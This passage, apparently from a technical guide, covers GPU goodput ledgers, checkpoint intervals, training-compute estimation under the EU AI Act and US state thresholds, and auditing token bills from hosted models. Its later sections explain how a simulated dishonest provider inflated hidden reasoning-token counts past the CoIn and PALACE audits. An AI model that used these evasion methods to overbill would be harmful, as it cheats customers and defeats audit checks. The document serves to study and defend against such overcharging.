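| *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* | Six recommendation models | Not given | 59–85% before improvements, 80–93% after |

The share of time spent training fell to 44% at 100,000 GPUs because each failure stopped the whole job for about 10 minutes, leaving 8 productive minutes in every 18. Meta's new method splits the GPUs into groups and restarts only the group that contains the failure, while the others continue.

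These percentages follow different rules. Reflection AI's 77.0% includes 1.7 days in which the company used the cluster for other purposes, and without them the figure would be about 83%. NVIDIA's tool leaves the time spent waiting for replacement servers out of the total:

goodput = (total − lost work − resuming − rescheduling − saving) ÷ (total − rescheduling)

If the example run's unavailable hours counted as rescheduling, the tool would report 92 ÷ 97, or 94.8%, even though only 92% of the billed hours were productive. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, a study of Google's AI chips by Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, separately measures how often a job has all the chips it needs (97% in the example) and how much of that time it makes progress (94.8%). Multiplying the two gives 92%.

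Based on published failure rates, the example cluster would be expected to have 18 interruptions in 30 days at Meta's recent rate, 29 at the Llama 3 rate for unexpected interruptions, 47 at Reflection AI's rate and 55 at Lablup's. The two highest rates come from newer chips, though the differences may be due as much to software and operators as to hardware.

The length of each stop varies even more. Reflection AI needed a median of 9.7 minutes to reach the first resumed step, while Lablup needed a median of 31 minutes just to load the checkpoint and data. For jobs on 1,440 to 2,048 accelerators, about the size of the example, *SIGMA* (2025) reports that automation cut the average recovery time from 2.52 hours to 0.16 over five months. With 29 interruptions, that would reduce the time lost from 10% of the month to 0.6%. Setting up communication between the GPUs can take up much of a restart.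 *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case where this took 1,000 seconds on 2,048 GPUs, whereas Meta's customized software does it in 17 seconds on 16,000.

These figures make the example's losses plausible. Suppose the job stops 29 times in a month, takes 31 minutes to restart each time, and spends 30 seconds saving a checkpoint every hour. Restarts then take 15 hours and checkpoints 6, so the cluster is idle for 21 hours, or 2.9% of the month. If each crash also destroys half a checkpoint interval of work on average, the job loses another 14.5 hours, or 2.0%. Lablup's records support that assumption, since its runs mostly saved every 2.2 hours and lost 0.98 hours per crash.

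The ledger also shows whether the job saves too often or too seldom. A standard formula, which Lablup uses, gives the best interval as:

best interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If each save takes 30 seconds and a failure occurs every 24.8 hours, the best interval between saves is about 39 minutes. Saving at that interval instead of every hour would move some GPU-hours from the redone class to the idle class and cut the bill by about 0.26%, or $9,400. For most of its run, Lablup's team saved about a third as often as the formula gives.

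The tenant should record the cause of each stop as well as its length, since it can claim only for faults on the provider's side. Meta attributed 78% of unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and the same share in the 32,000-GPU job to hardware. The leading cause changed from faulty GPUs to GPU memory. Another 5.5% of interruptions in the later job came from numerical errors, including chips that calculated wrongly without reporting a fault. Meta traced all 37 of these interruptions to seven servers, and some investigations took days. Such faults can make the redone class much larger, because the tenant may have to return to a checkpoint from before the errors began.

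### How the ledger goes wrong

Missing samples can look like idle GPUs. Engineers pause DCGM to use NVIDIA's developer profilers, and while paused it returns blank values for every GPU it monitors. Some older GPUs can't read all the counters at once, so DCGM alternates between counters and returns zeros if the tenant samples too quickly. If engineers paused DCGM across the whole example cluster for two hours and the ledger recorded the blanks as zeros, it would count 4,096 productive GPU-hours as idle. The training log would reveal the error because it would still show steps of normal length.

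Readings can also be too far apart to time a checkpoint. Lablup took one every 30 seconds, but a typical checkpoint took only about 18 seconds, so it had to estimate the checkpoint's length from how many consecutive readings showed heavy writing to storage. The training log can record how long each save takes.

When clocks disagree, the two records show the same events at different times. A GPU may appear to start work before the logged start of the step, always by the same amount. A three-second error hardly changes the monthly totals, but it makes comparisons between individual steps of 4.92 seconds meaningless. Checkpoints are convenient for aligning the records. Lablup saw GPU activity dip across the cluster just as writes to storage surged, so a server whose dip comes three seconds late probably has a clock running three seconds fast.

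A job can also hang without crashing. At Reflection AI, a bug in the communication software caused a job to hang after a network card failed, until a timer killed it. The log of such a hang contains a long gap with no error message. The ledger should count this gap as idle from the last completed step, because counting idle time only from the crash message would record the hang as training.

Slow servers are harder to find. In a synchronous job they hold up all the others, so every server records the same step time and the ledger counts the lost time as productive. If one server slowed the example job by 10% for a week, the tenant would lose about 34,400 GPU-hours of work, or $86,000, but the hours recorded in the four classes would not change. Lablup didn't record the time of each step, so its operators noticed slow servers only when one training session ran slower than another. Checking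 once a day isn't enough, because slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, according to research cited in *MCCL* (2026).

A tenant can tell from step times that something is slow, after allowing for normal variation. The speed of Meta's Llama 3 run varied by 1–2% with the time of day because GPUs slow down in the midday heat. To find the server causing a slowdown, Salpekar and colleagues add up how long each GPU spends in shared communication. A GPU that spends much less time there than the others is arriving last, and the others are waiting for it. In a related test of jobs that had stopped completely, their tool identified the right server in 97.8% of about 1,500 deliberately caused failures.

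Even then, the provider may not be at fault. Lablup cites a study in which slow participants affected 42.5% of jobs, mainly because the software had divided the work unevenly or paused to clear memory. The tenant can test this by moving the slow participant's share of the work to another server. If the work is still slow there, the cause is in the tenant's own program.

The slow period after each restart also falls into the productive class. At Reflection AI, the job took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed, and 19 times it crashed again before it fully recovered. Averaged over all steps, its GPUs ran about one-seventh below their steady speed. A tenant can measure this loss by comparing each step's time with the normal step time and listing the excess separately.

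Finally, hours can be recorded against the wrong model. Google Cloud warns that reusing a run's name mixes the logs of the old and new runs. Lablup's operators kept suspect servers out of the main job by starting small jobs on them, so the scheduling records showed these servers as occupied although they added nothing to the model. Researchers also leave different things out of their totals. *Backward-State Policy Is Part of the Learning Algorithm* (2026) reports 5,856 GPU-hours for 112 training runs, a total that excludes start-up, test launches and abandoned runs, all of which a provider would normally bill.

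To catch double counting and unlogged work, the tenant gives every job a unique name and assigns each server-minute to only one job. If the jobs on a server add up to more hours than the invoice shows, the ledger includes some hours twice. If the GPU counters show heavy work in a minute that belongs to no job, someone has run a program without logging it. Either error would carry over into any estimate of how much computation went into the model.

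## Working out the training compute of a model

The example job used 92% of its billed GPU-hours on progress that it kept, according to the ledger. The tenant needs a count in FLOP rather than hours to know how much computation went into the model. It can multiply the number of GPUs by their running time and speed, or it can work out how many operations it takes to train a network of that size on that much text. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, and a developer may use either.

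### Counting from the hardware

The Commission's hardware method uses the same formula as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the number of GPUs × seconds × peak rate × utilization. With an assumed utilization of 40%, the example run comes to:

2,048 × 2,592,000 s × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The tenant can read the first three numbers off the invoice and the chip's specification sheet, but utilization is harder to determine. The formula needs model FLOP utilization, which is the number of operations the model mathematically requires divided by the number the chips could have done at peak rate in the same time. The Commission's annex calls for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" without saying how to measure it, so a tenant might reasonably use the figure of that name in nvidia-smi. That figure is usually close to 100% in a training run, so the formula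 would give 5.2 × 10²⁴, two and a half times too much.

The utilization also has to be an average over the same hours it is multiplied by. The example's 40% is an average over all the billed hours, including the 8% in which training made no lasting progress. The average over only the productive hours is 0.40 ÷ 0.92, or about 0.435. Using either average with its own hours gives the same total, 2.1 × 10²⁴. Multiplying 0.435 by all the billed hours overstates the total by 9%, and multiplying 0.40 by the productive hours understates it by 8%.

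Few clusters stay the same size for a month. The Commission advises applying the formula separately to each period in which the number of GPUs was constant, then adding the results. If the cluster mixes chip types, the developer uses an average peak rate, weighted by the number of chips of each type. That average is accurate only if all the types ran for the same length of time at similar utilization, so calculating each type separately is safer.

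### Counting from the model

A language model consists mostly of large matrices of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To process one token, the program multiplies a list of numbers by each matrix in turn. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass, which ends in a prediction of the next token, takes about two operations per parameter.

The program then works backwards through the layers to find out how to improve the prediction. At each matrix it does two calculations, each about as large as the forward one:

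- how the error depends on the numbers that entered the layer, which the layer before it needs in order to continue
- how the error depends on the parameters themselves, which the program needs in order to adjust them

The backward pass therefore costs about four operations per parameter, which makes six in all for each token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, counting a token each time the model trains on it. Adjusting the parameters takes a few more operations, but the program does this only once per step, and each step in the example has 10 million tokens. Even 20 operations per parameter per step would add less than a millionth to the total.

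For the formula, the Commission cites *Scaling laws for neural language models*, a 2020 paper whose lead author, Jared Kaplan, is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic. In the example, it gives:

6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 5 × 10¹² = 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The two methods agree only because the example assumes a utilization that makes them agree. In practice, developers often calculate utilization by dividing 6 × P × D by the chips' peak capacity. Putting that number back into the hardware formula returns 6 × P × D regardless of how much compute the GPUs actually performed, so the result can't verify the estimate.

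A real check needs a separate measurement, which the training log supplies for the hours. Each step of 10 million tokens requires 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations and took 4.92 seconds, in which 1,987 GPUs could do about 9.7 × 10¹⁸ at peak rate. The ratio is 0.43, in line with the ledger. For the operations, the tenant can calibrate the chip's own counters during the acceptance test. If a GPU's counter shows 90% tensor activity while it multiplies matrices at a known 678 trillion FLOP/s, and 57% during training at the same clock speed, the GPU is probably doing about 430 trillion FLOP/s in training, or 43% of its peak.

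One of the Commission's own examples suggests that assuming a utilization can make an estimate very wrong. Model H, an unnamed language model with a billion parameters, was trained for 370,000 H100-hours. Assuming 50% utilization, the Commission estimates its training compute at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the other formula, that much compute corresponds to training on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as for any other language model in the list. It seems likelier that the GPUs ran well below 50% utilization than that the training process was unusual.

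### Long texts, experts and reinforcement learning

The factor of six holds for a dense transformer, in which every token passes through every parameter, trained on fairly short stretches of text. A transformer also compares each token with the earlier ones in the same stretch, known as the context. The cost of these comparisons grows with the length of the context and doesn't depend on the parameters that the formula counts. For each token in training, it is about:

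6 × layers × width × context length

The width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. A 70-billion-parameter model might have 80 layers and a width of 8,192. If it trains on stretches of 8,192 tokens, the comparisons add about 8% to the count the formula gives. With stretches of 131,072 tokens, they add 123%. A developer that used the longer stretches for only the last tenth of its tokens would have to add about 19%.

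The Commission's guidelines do limit the formula to large models, but their definition of "large" looks like a mistake. They count a model as large if its number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the context length in tokens. Every modern language model passes that test, since one-twelfth of 131,072 is only about 11,000. The derivation requires comparing one-twelfth of the context length with the model's width instead. On that test, the example model would pass comfortably at 8,192 tokens and fail at 131,072.

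The formula overestimates the training compute of a mixture-of-experts model if it counts all the parameters. Such a model has many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so the formula should use the active parameters, those that a typical token passes through. Suppose a model has 560 billion parameters, of which 70 billion are active, and trains on the example's 5 trillion tokens. The active parameters give 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all the parameters gives 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold for the most demanding rules. The Commission offers the shortcut only for dense models, so a developer of a mixture-of-experts model has to count the operations in one pass and multiply by the number of passes.

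Reinforcement learning usually follows the initial training. The model writes answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing an answer takes only forward passes, at two operations per active parameter for each token, while learning from it takes the usual six. Leaving out the cost of reading the problems, the total is:

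C ≈ 2 × P × tokens written + 6 × P × tokens learned from

If the example model writes a trillion tokens and learns from all of them, reinforcement learning adds 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 27%. If the model learns from only a quarter of them, it adds 2.45 × 10²³ FLOP. A training log that recorded only the tokens used for learning would leave out more than half of this added compute, so the log has to include the discarded answers too.

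When using the hardware method, the tenant should treat reinforcement learning as a separate period with its own utilization. Utilization is usually lower than in ordinary training because the model generates one token at a time and the GPU spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory.

### Operations needed and operations executed

Model FLOP are the operations that the training mathematics requires, while hardware FLOP are all the operations the chips execute, including repeated ones. The biggest difference between them often comes from a memory-saving technique. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, but storing all of them takes a lot of GPU memory, so many programs keep only some and recalculate the rest during the backward pass.

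Recalculating everything once adds a second forward pass, so the chips execute eight operations per parameter for every six the model needs. A developer that declares 10²⁵ FLOP has then executed about 1.33 × 10²⁵. A program that is very short of memory can discard more and recalculate some layers several times. If this averages one and a half extra forward passes, the chips execute nine operations for every six needed, and a declared 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to 1.5 × 10²⁵ executed.

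Both figures are correct, but they suit different purposes. The Commission's guidelines let developers leave out this recalculation, so the declaration would comply with them. An inspector working from chip counters would arrive at 1.5 × 10²⁵ and might suspect hidden training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes accounting for duplicated operations among the practical problems a verification scheme has to solve. A developer can make its declaration easier to check by recording which memory-saving settings it used at each stage of training.

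The same issue arises when the tenant estimates compute from the counters. If the example job recalculated everything once, its chips would run at 53% of their peak over the month instead of 40%, and the counters would give an estimate of 2.8 × 10²⁴. The tenant has to multiply this by six-eighths to get the compute the model requires.

### An error budget

An error budget lists what could make the estimate wrong and by how much. For the example run, starting from 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP:

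| Source of error | What goes wrong | Change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | The tenant combines the 8-bit peak rate with a utilization measured against the 16-bit one | +100% |
| Utilization | It assumes 50% instead of 40% | +25% |
| Recalculation | It counts everything the chips executed | +33% |
| Redone work | It includes steps lost in crashes | +2% |
| Split runs | It forgets a second provider that did 30% of the work | −30% |
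| Bought synthetic data | It leaves out the work of generating the text | −9% to −49% of the full total |

The H100 processes 8-bit numbers at about twice the speed of 16-bit ones. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply on the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that moves to 8-bit training can double its FLOP without renting another GPU. At the 8-bit peak rate, the example cluster's theoretical maximum for the month rises from 5.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.05 × 10²⁵. An estimate from billing data alone could therefore fall on either side of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, depending on the number format used in training. The tenant should measure utilization against the same peak rate that it puts in the formula. If a run mixes formats, it is easier to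 count operations from the model.

In the example, the steps that had to be repeated took 29,491 GPU-hours and about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 2% of the total. The Commission's rule covers compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", and it is open to interpretation whether that includes the lost steps, which adjusted the parameters but whose adjustments were then discarded. A cautious developer can include them, since 2% will rarely matter. After a long run of silent numerical errors, the share could be much larger, and the developer should state whether it included them.

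A developer that wants an accurate total for a run that spans several providers can keep a record for each model, listing every checkpoint, the checkpoint it was trained from, and the cluster used. The same record covers models that start from the parameters of an older one. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to produce the older parameters counts towards the new model. If the example model had started from one that took 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its total would be 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although the month's invoice would be the same.

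Synthetic data, text written by another AI model, can be the largest item and the hardest to estimate. For data that isn't publicly accessible, the Commission requires developers to count the forward passes that generated it, including those for text that was later discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count all 100. A developer that buys such data has to count operations that someone else carried out.

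Suppose the example tenant bought 500 billion tokens from a company whose model has 200 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, generating them took 2 × 10²³ FLOP. If the seller kept only one token in ten, it took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as training the model itself. The tenant can't work out the seller's compute from the data it received, so the purchase contract should require the seller to state how many tokens it generated and the size of the model it used.

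The Commission allows an overall error of 30% of the reported estimate. Small independent errors fit within that margin because they partly cancel. Three errors of 10% each typically combine to about 17%. Omissions don't cancel, and several of the mistakes in the table would exceed the margin on their own. A tenant that forgot the second provider would report 1.47 × 10²⁴, and the true figure would be 43% higher.

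### What the laws count

The AI Act and the American state laws attach duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, but they set different thresholds and count compute differently.

According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the guidelines presume that a model that can generate text, images or video is a general-purpose model if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, they presume that it carries "systemic risk", which brings further duties, and the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold. (The EU AI Act calls the developer the "provider", which doesn't mean the cloud provider.) Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

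The two thresholds use different counts. Below the systemic-risk level, training compute means only the operations that directly contribute to adjusting the model's parameters. To decide whether a model carries systemic risk, the developer has to add up all the compute that contributed to its capabilities, including private synthetic data. It may leave out:

- tests of the finished model, such as safety evaluations
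- exploratory research and failed experiments whose results it discarded
- the training of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning
- the training of a larger "parent" model from which the new one learns
- synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- recalculation to save memory

The exemption for parent models matters most for small models. A company can train a very large model, use text it generates to train a small one, and count only the compute used to generate that text and train the small model.

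Developers have to document their method, assumptions and uncertainty. The 30% margin makes some estimates below the second threshold inconclusive, because the true value behind an estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ could be 1.04 × 10²⁵. At 2.1 × 10²⁴, the example model is well above the first threshold and at just over a fifth of the second. Of the errors in its budget, only a very large purchase of synthetic data could change its legal position.

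California's threshold is ten times the EU's upper one. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same threshold and counting rule but does not take effect until 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Illinois adopted the same threshold in a law its governor signed in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), Illinois is the first of the three states to require yearly audits by independent third parties.

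| | EU, for systemic risk | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
| Private synthetic data | Included, with discarded text | No specific rule |
| Recalculation to save memory | May be left out | No specific rule |
| Method of estimation | Any, if documented | None prescribed |
| Error allowed | 30% | None stated |

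The gaps in the state laws could determine whether a developer near the threshold is covered. Suppose a model needs 9 × 10²⁵ operations, but the developer's chips execute 1.2 × 10²⁶ because they repeat some calculations. The developer would fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶ if "computing power" means the operations the model needs, but above it if the term means everything the chips did. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider, among other factors, whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether other parties can verify this.

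Knowing the compute in advance is important because SB 53 also covers developers that have begun training a model and intend to use that much computing power. They can estimate it before renting any GPUs by multiplying the planned tokens by the model's size, while the hardware method would require them to guess the GPUs' utilization.

### What a developer can settle from its own records

Outsiders usually have to estimate each of these inputs. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that the 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning.

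Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. In the LessWrong thread, Nesov explains that guess and how the disclosure changed it. The guess depended partly on Anthropic's profit margins on selling access to the models, and so on how busy its GPUs were when serving customers. The last row below applies the usual formula to Nesov's other numbers.

| | Before the disclosure | After it |
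|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Utilization when serving customers | 0.6–0.7 | About 0.4 |
| Implied training compute | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

Nesov's two sets of assumptions are both plausible, but they give compute estimates that differ by a factor of four and fall on opposite sides of the 10²⁶ line. Model size affects the estimate twice, because Nesov assumes that a larger model also trains on proportionally more text. Nesov could correct the inputs only because Anthropic had published an upper limit, and other combinations of inputs would fit that limit just as well. Anthropic's staff can instead look up the model's size and number format in its configuration files, and the number of tokens in its training logs.

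To use the hardware method, outsiders would need to know how many GPUs Anthropic used, for how long, and at what utilization. They would have difficulty estimating utilization even if they knew the other two. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilization for a given job and cluster as an open research problem.

Anthropic's disclosure covers only "most" of its models, and Nesov thinks the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10²⁶. Nesov also treats the number format behind Anthropic's figure as unknown. Outsiders cannot confirm the figure without access to the records of Anthropic or its cloud providers.

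The statement has nevertheless entered the debate about where to set the legal threshold. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that a 10²⁶ threshold could miss capable models. Anthropic had backed SB 53 with that threshold as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to add more models from Anthropic than from most competitors, because he assumes Anthropic trains more efficiently. He acknowledged that he can't check this assumption because the other companies also keep their training figures secret.

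## Checking token bills from hosted models

When a company sends questions to someone else's model, the provider (here the company that runs the model or resells access to it) charges for each token, a word or piece of a word, that goes in or comes out. Unlike a developer that trains its own model, the customer can't look up the token count in its own logs, and it has no GPU to test.

### Recounting the visible text

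The charge for a request usually has three parts:

charge = (input − cached) × input price + cached × cached price + output × output price

A tenant can check a token bill by multiplying the number of new input, cached input and output tokens by their prices and adding the results. Input is everything the tenant sends. Cached input is the part that the provider has recently processed and can reuse, usually at a discount. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to a 25-turn conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which used 139,025 input tokens, 67,705 of them cached, and 201,060 output tokens. At $2.50 per million tokens for new input, $1.25 for cached input and $10 for output, the total is $2.27, the same as OpenAI charged.

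A tenant can check token counts by saving every request and answer and running them through the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Companies that release their models for download also publish the tokenizer and the template that puts markers around each message. For a closed model, the tenant may have only an approximate tokenizer or a counting tool that the provider runs.

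In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent very short messages to 75 downloadable models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, and compared the reported input tokens with their own count. The two differed for 44% of the models. Some providers reported fewer tokens than expected, and some gave different counts for identical messages. Nine consistently reported more, by between 1 and 25 tokens, probably because the provider had added its own instructions. Twenty-five extra tokens would add 19% to a 130-token request but only 0.25% to one of 10,000 tokens. At an assumed $1 per million input tokens, they would cost $25 over a million requests.

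### Why the totals still differ

Most gaps between a tenant's count and the invoice have ordinary causes, and the largest is usually repetition. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the tenant's software resends the whole conversation each time. Suppose an agent (a program that lets a model work through a task in steps) takes ten steps, each adding 1,000 tokens to the conversation. The final transcript has 10,000 tokens, but the provider processes 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 input tokens. If the provider charges half price for the 45,000 repeated tokens, the tenant pays the price of 32,500 new ones. The tenant should therefore log each request exactly as its software sends it, including tool results and start-up files that never appear on the screen.

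Retries also inflate the total. When a request times out, the tenant's software often sends it again, and Lin and colleagues' test program allowed up to 15 retries. If the tenant logs only the successful attempt but the provider also charges for one that finished too late, the invoice will exceed the tenant's count. Streaming, in which the provider sends the answer piece by piece, causes a similar problem. The usage record often arrives with the last piece, so a broken connection can leave the tenant with part of an answer and no record, even though the model may have written the rest. If every attempt has an identifier, the tenant can match these cases one by one.

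A price error is easier to find. Lin and colleagues checked ten anonymized gateways, companies that resell access to several developers' models through one account. For GPT-4o, eight charged exactly what the formula predicted, one charged 7.6% more, and one charged 62.8% more ($11.09 instead of $6.81). The prediction used the token counts that each gateway reported, so the check could not detect a wrong count. The prediction also set cached tokens to zero where a gateway gave no discount for them, and the figures for seven of the ten contain no cached tokens. A gateway can therefore match the formula while charging full price for repeated text.

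### Hidden reasoning tokens

When a model reasons before it answers, users can recount only a small part of the bill, because the provider normally withholds the reasoning or replaces it with a short summary. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* that OpenAI and Google both state in their documentation that they bill for reasoning tokens. The paper reproduces the usage record of one request to OpenAI's o4-mini, which lists 130 input tokens and 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 were reasoning. The user could recount only the other 326, or 11% of the output.

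In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured 25 to 46 hidden reasoning tokens for every answer token on four OpenAI models of the time. They explain that providers hide the reasoning because it is long and messy, competitors could use it to copy the model, and attackers could use it to get around safety measures. One test of OpenAI's o3 used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. More than 60% of the cost was for hidden reasoning, so overstating the hidden tokens by 30% would have cost over $12,000.

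### Two proposals for auditing the hidden count

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, propose that the provider commit itself to the hidden text without revealing it:

1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks. It turns each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, using a program that the auditor chooses.
2. It hashes the embeddings for each token, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. It gives that final hash to an auditor whom both sides trust.
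3. A user who questions a bill picks a block and some tokens in it at random. For each token, the provider gives the auditor the embeddings and the neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the final hash. With 2,624 reasoning tokens, each check needs 12 neighbouring hashes.
4. Two small neural networks judge whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. This is meant to catch a provider that pads the reasoning with filler.

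If the scores are too low, the user picks another block, and the auditor flags the provider only if the blocks run out without a pass. In tests, CoIn caught up to 94.7% of inflated counts when fabricated tokens outnumbered real ones three to one, but 40.1% when the provider forged only 10% of the tokens. The networks also misjudge honest text, and the one that compares blocks with answers was wrong about roughly 12% of genuine blocks. The auditor sees less than 4% of the tokens, which protects the provider's secrets. However, the scheme needs the provider's cooperation from the start.

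PALACE, the system in *Predictive Auditing*, requires less from the provider. It estimates the number of hidden tokens from the prompt and the answer. The provider releases a sample of prompts, answers and reasoning, and the auditor trains a language model to predict the reasoning's length. A second, smaller program sorts each new question by subject, such as mathematics or medicine, so the auditor can use a version of the model trained for that subject. If the prediction is too far from the billed count, the auditor flags the request.

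Predicting the number of reasoning tokens is hard because a model can use very different amounts of reasoning on similar questions. In one test, PALACE came within 33% of the true count 63.81% of the time, while the simpler methods tested stayed below 50%. By that measure, a prediction from about 1,760 to 3,490 would count as correct for a request with 2,624 reasoning tokens. An auditor can learn more from the total over thousands of requests than from any single request, because random errors partly cancel. A small, consistent overstatement could still be mistaken for prediction error.

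### Why these audits are only consistency checks

In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested CoIn and PALACE against a simulated dishonest provider. In CoIn's most permissive setting, the provider could overstate hidden usage by 1,469% on average without detection, turning a $100 reasoning bill into one of about $1,569. PALACE's predicted token count rose by 247% on average when the provider had tampered with the auditor's training data, and by up to 30% when it had not.

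The CoIn figure comes from reasoning two to seven blocks long, with 256 tokens per block, and shorter reasoning generally allowed larger overstatements. The o4-mini request above would fill more than ten blocks. The percentage may not hold for longer reasoning, but the argument doesn't depend on its exact value.

An auditor who can't see the model, the tokenizer or the computation has to check something else that should accompany an honest count. CoIn checks whether the committed text looks relevant, and PALACE checks whether the count looks plausible. Hoque and colleagues point out that passing such a check doesn't establish that the model generated the tokens. CoIn's hashes prove that the provider hasn't changed the text since committing to it, but the provider could have committed to text that the model never wrote while answering. The provider also supplies the evidence and can often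 run the audit privately before reporting anything. The audit then tests only whether the provider's reports agree with each other, which they can do even if the count is wrong.

Publishing the reasoning would not fully solve the problem, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. "Damascus" can be one token or four, and the user can't tell which split the model produced. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) shows that pay-per-token pricing rewards a provider for reporting a longer split. The incentive remains even if the provider reveals the probabilities with which its model chooses each token. Finding the longest plausible split would then take impractically long, but a quick approximate method finds longer ones at a low enough cost to make a profit. Hoque and colleagues tested a third audit, a statistical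 one that had the full reasoning text, and the simulated provider still overstated its total by 50.85%.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, an ICML paper, proposes charging by the character, since a given text has only one character count. It proves that this is the only pricing scheme that removes the provider's incentive to misreport token counts. Per-character pricing would also help people who write in languages other than English, whose text usually splits into more tokens. For hidden reasoning, users would still have to trust the provider's character count.

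Hoque and colleagues look for evidence outside the provider's control. A trusted execution environment could count the tokens of visible text and sign a receipt. For hidden reasoning, the receipt would also have to cover the model's computation, because otherwise the provider could feed in text that the model never generated. Alternatives are cryptographic proofs of the computation or having a trusted third party run it again. Hoque and colleagues discuss these options but do not build them, and the overhead at scale is unknown.

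Less demanding changes make cheating harder but don't rule it out. When the auditor chose CoIn's scoring program only after the provider had committed itself, the share of fabricated blocks that passed fell from 73% to 28% or less. Hoque and colleagues tested only three audit systems and don't claim that a reliable one is impossible.

### Correct counts for longer answers

A provider could also inflate the bill by making the model write more than it needs to, while reporting every token correctly. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a 40-request test for this. The customer asks 20 questions twice, once as they are and once with a request for step-by-step reasoning. The second answer should normally be much longer. If it is at most 60% longer on several questions, the provider may already be lengthening the first answer.

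Chen and colleagues ran the test on 15 anonymous services that sell access to GPT models, and it flagged seven. They say this doesn't prove misconduct, and there are reasons for caution. Six of the seven scored exactly the minimum for an alarm. All seven sold GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 models, while all four services selling the older GPT-4o mini scored zero. The researchers set the alarm level using smaller, downloadable models, so the newer GPT models may simply respond less to a request for more steps. A customer could check this by running the same test on OpenAI's own service.

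### Which model and which chip

Even when a bill counts tokens correctly, the provider may have served a different model from the one billed. Lin and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize models by their answers. The classifiers identified 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service as GPT-5, but only 13% of those from one gateway. Wang, Zhao and colleagues instead compared which tools a model chooses when several would do the same job. They found no sign of substitution in nine OpenAI models sold through OpenRouter.

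A customer may also want to know what hardware it is paying for. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, presented at ICML in 2025, describes a way to infer the type of GPU from a model's answers, using the same rounding differences that identify rented chips. With access to the model itself, the method told GPUs apart with 83.9% to 100% accuracy. With only the answers, which are all an ordinary customer has, it did up to three times as well as guessing, which would be at most 75% accuracy if there were four equally likely types of GPU. Such a result could be a reason to question the provider but would be weak evidence in a dispute, especially as a price per token may not promise any particular chip.

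### Evidence about named providers

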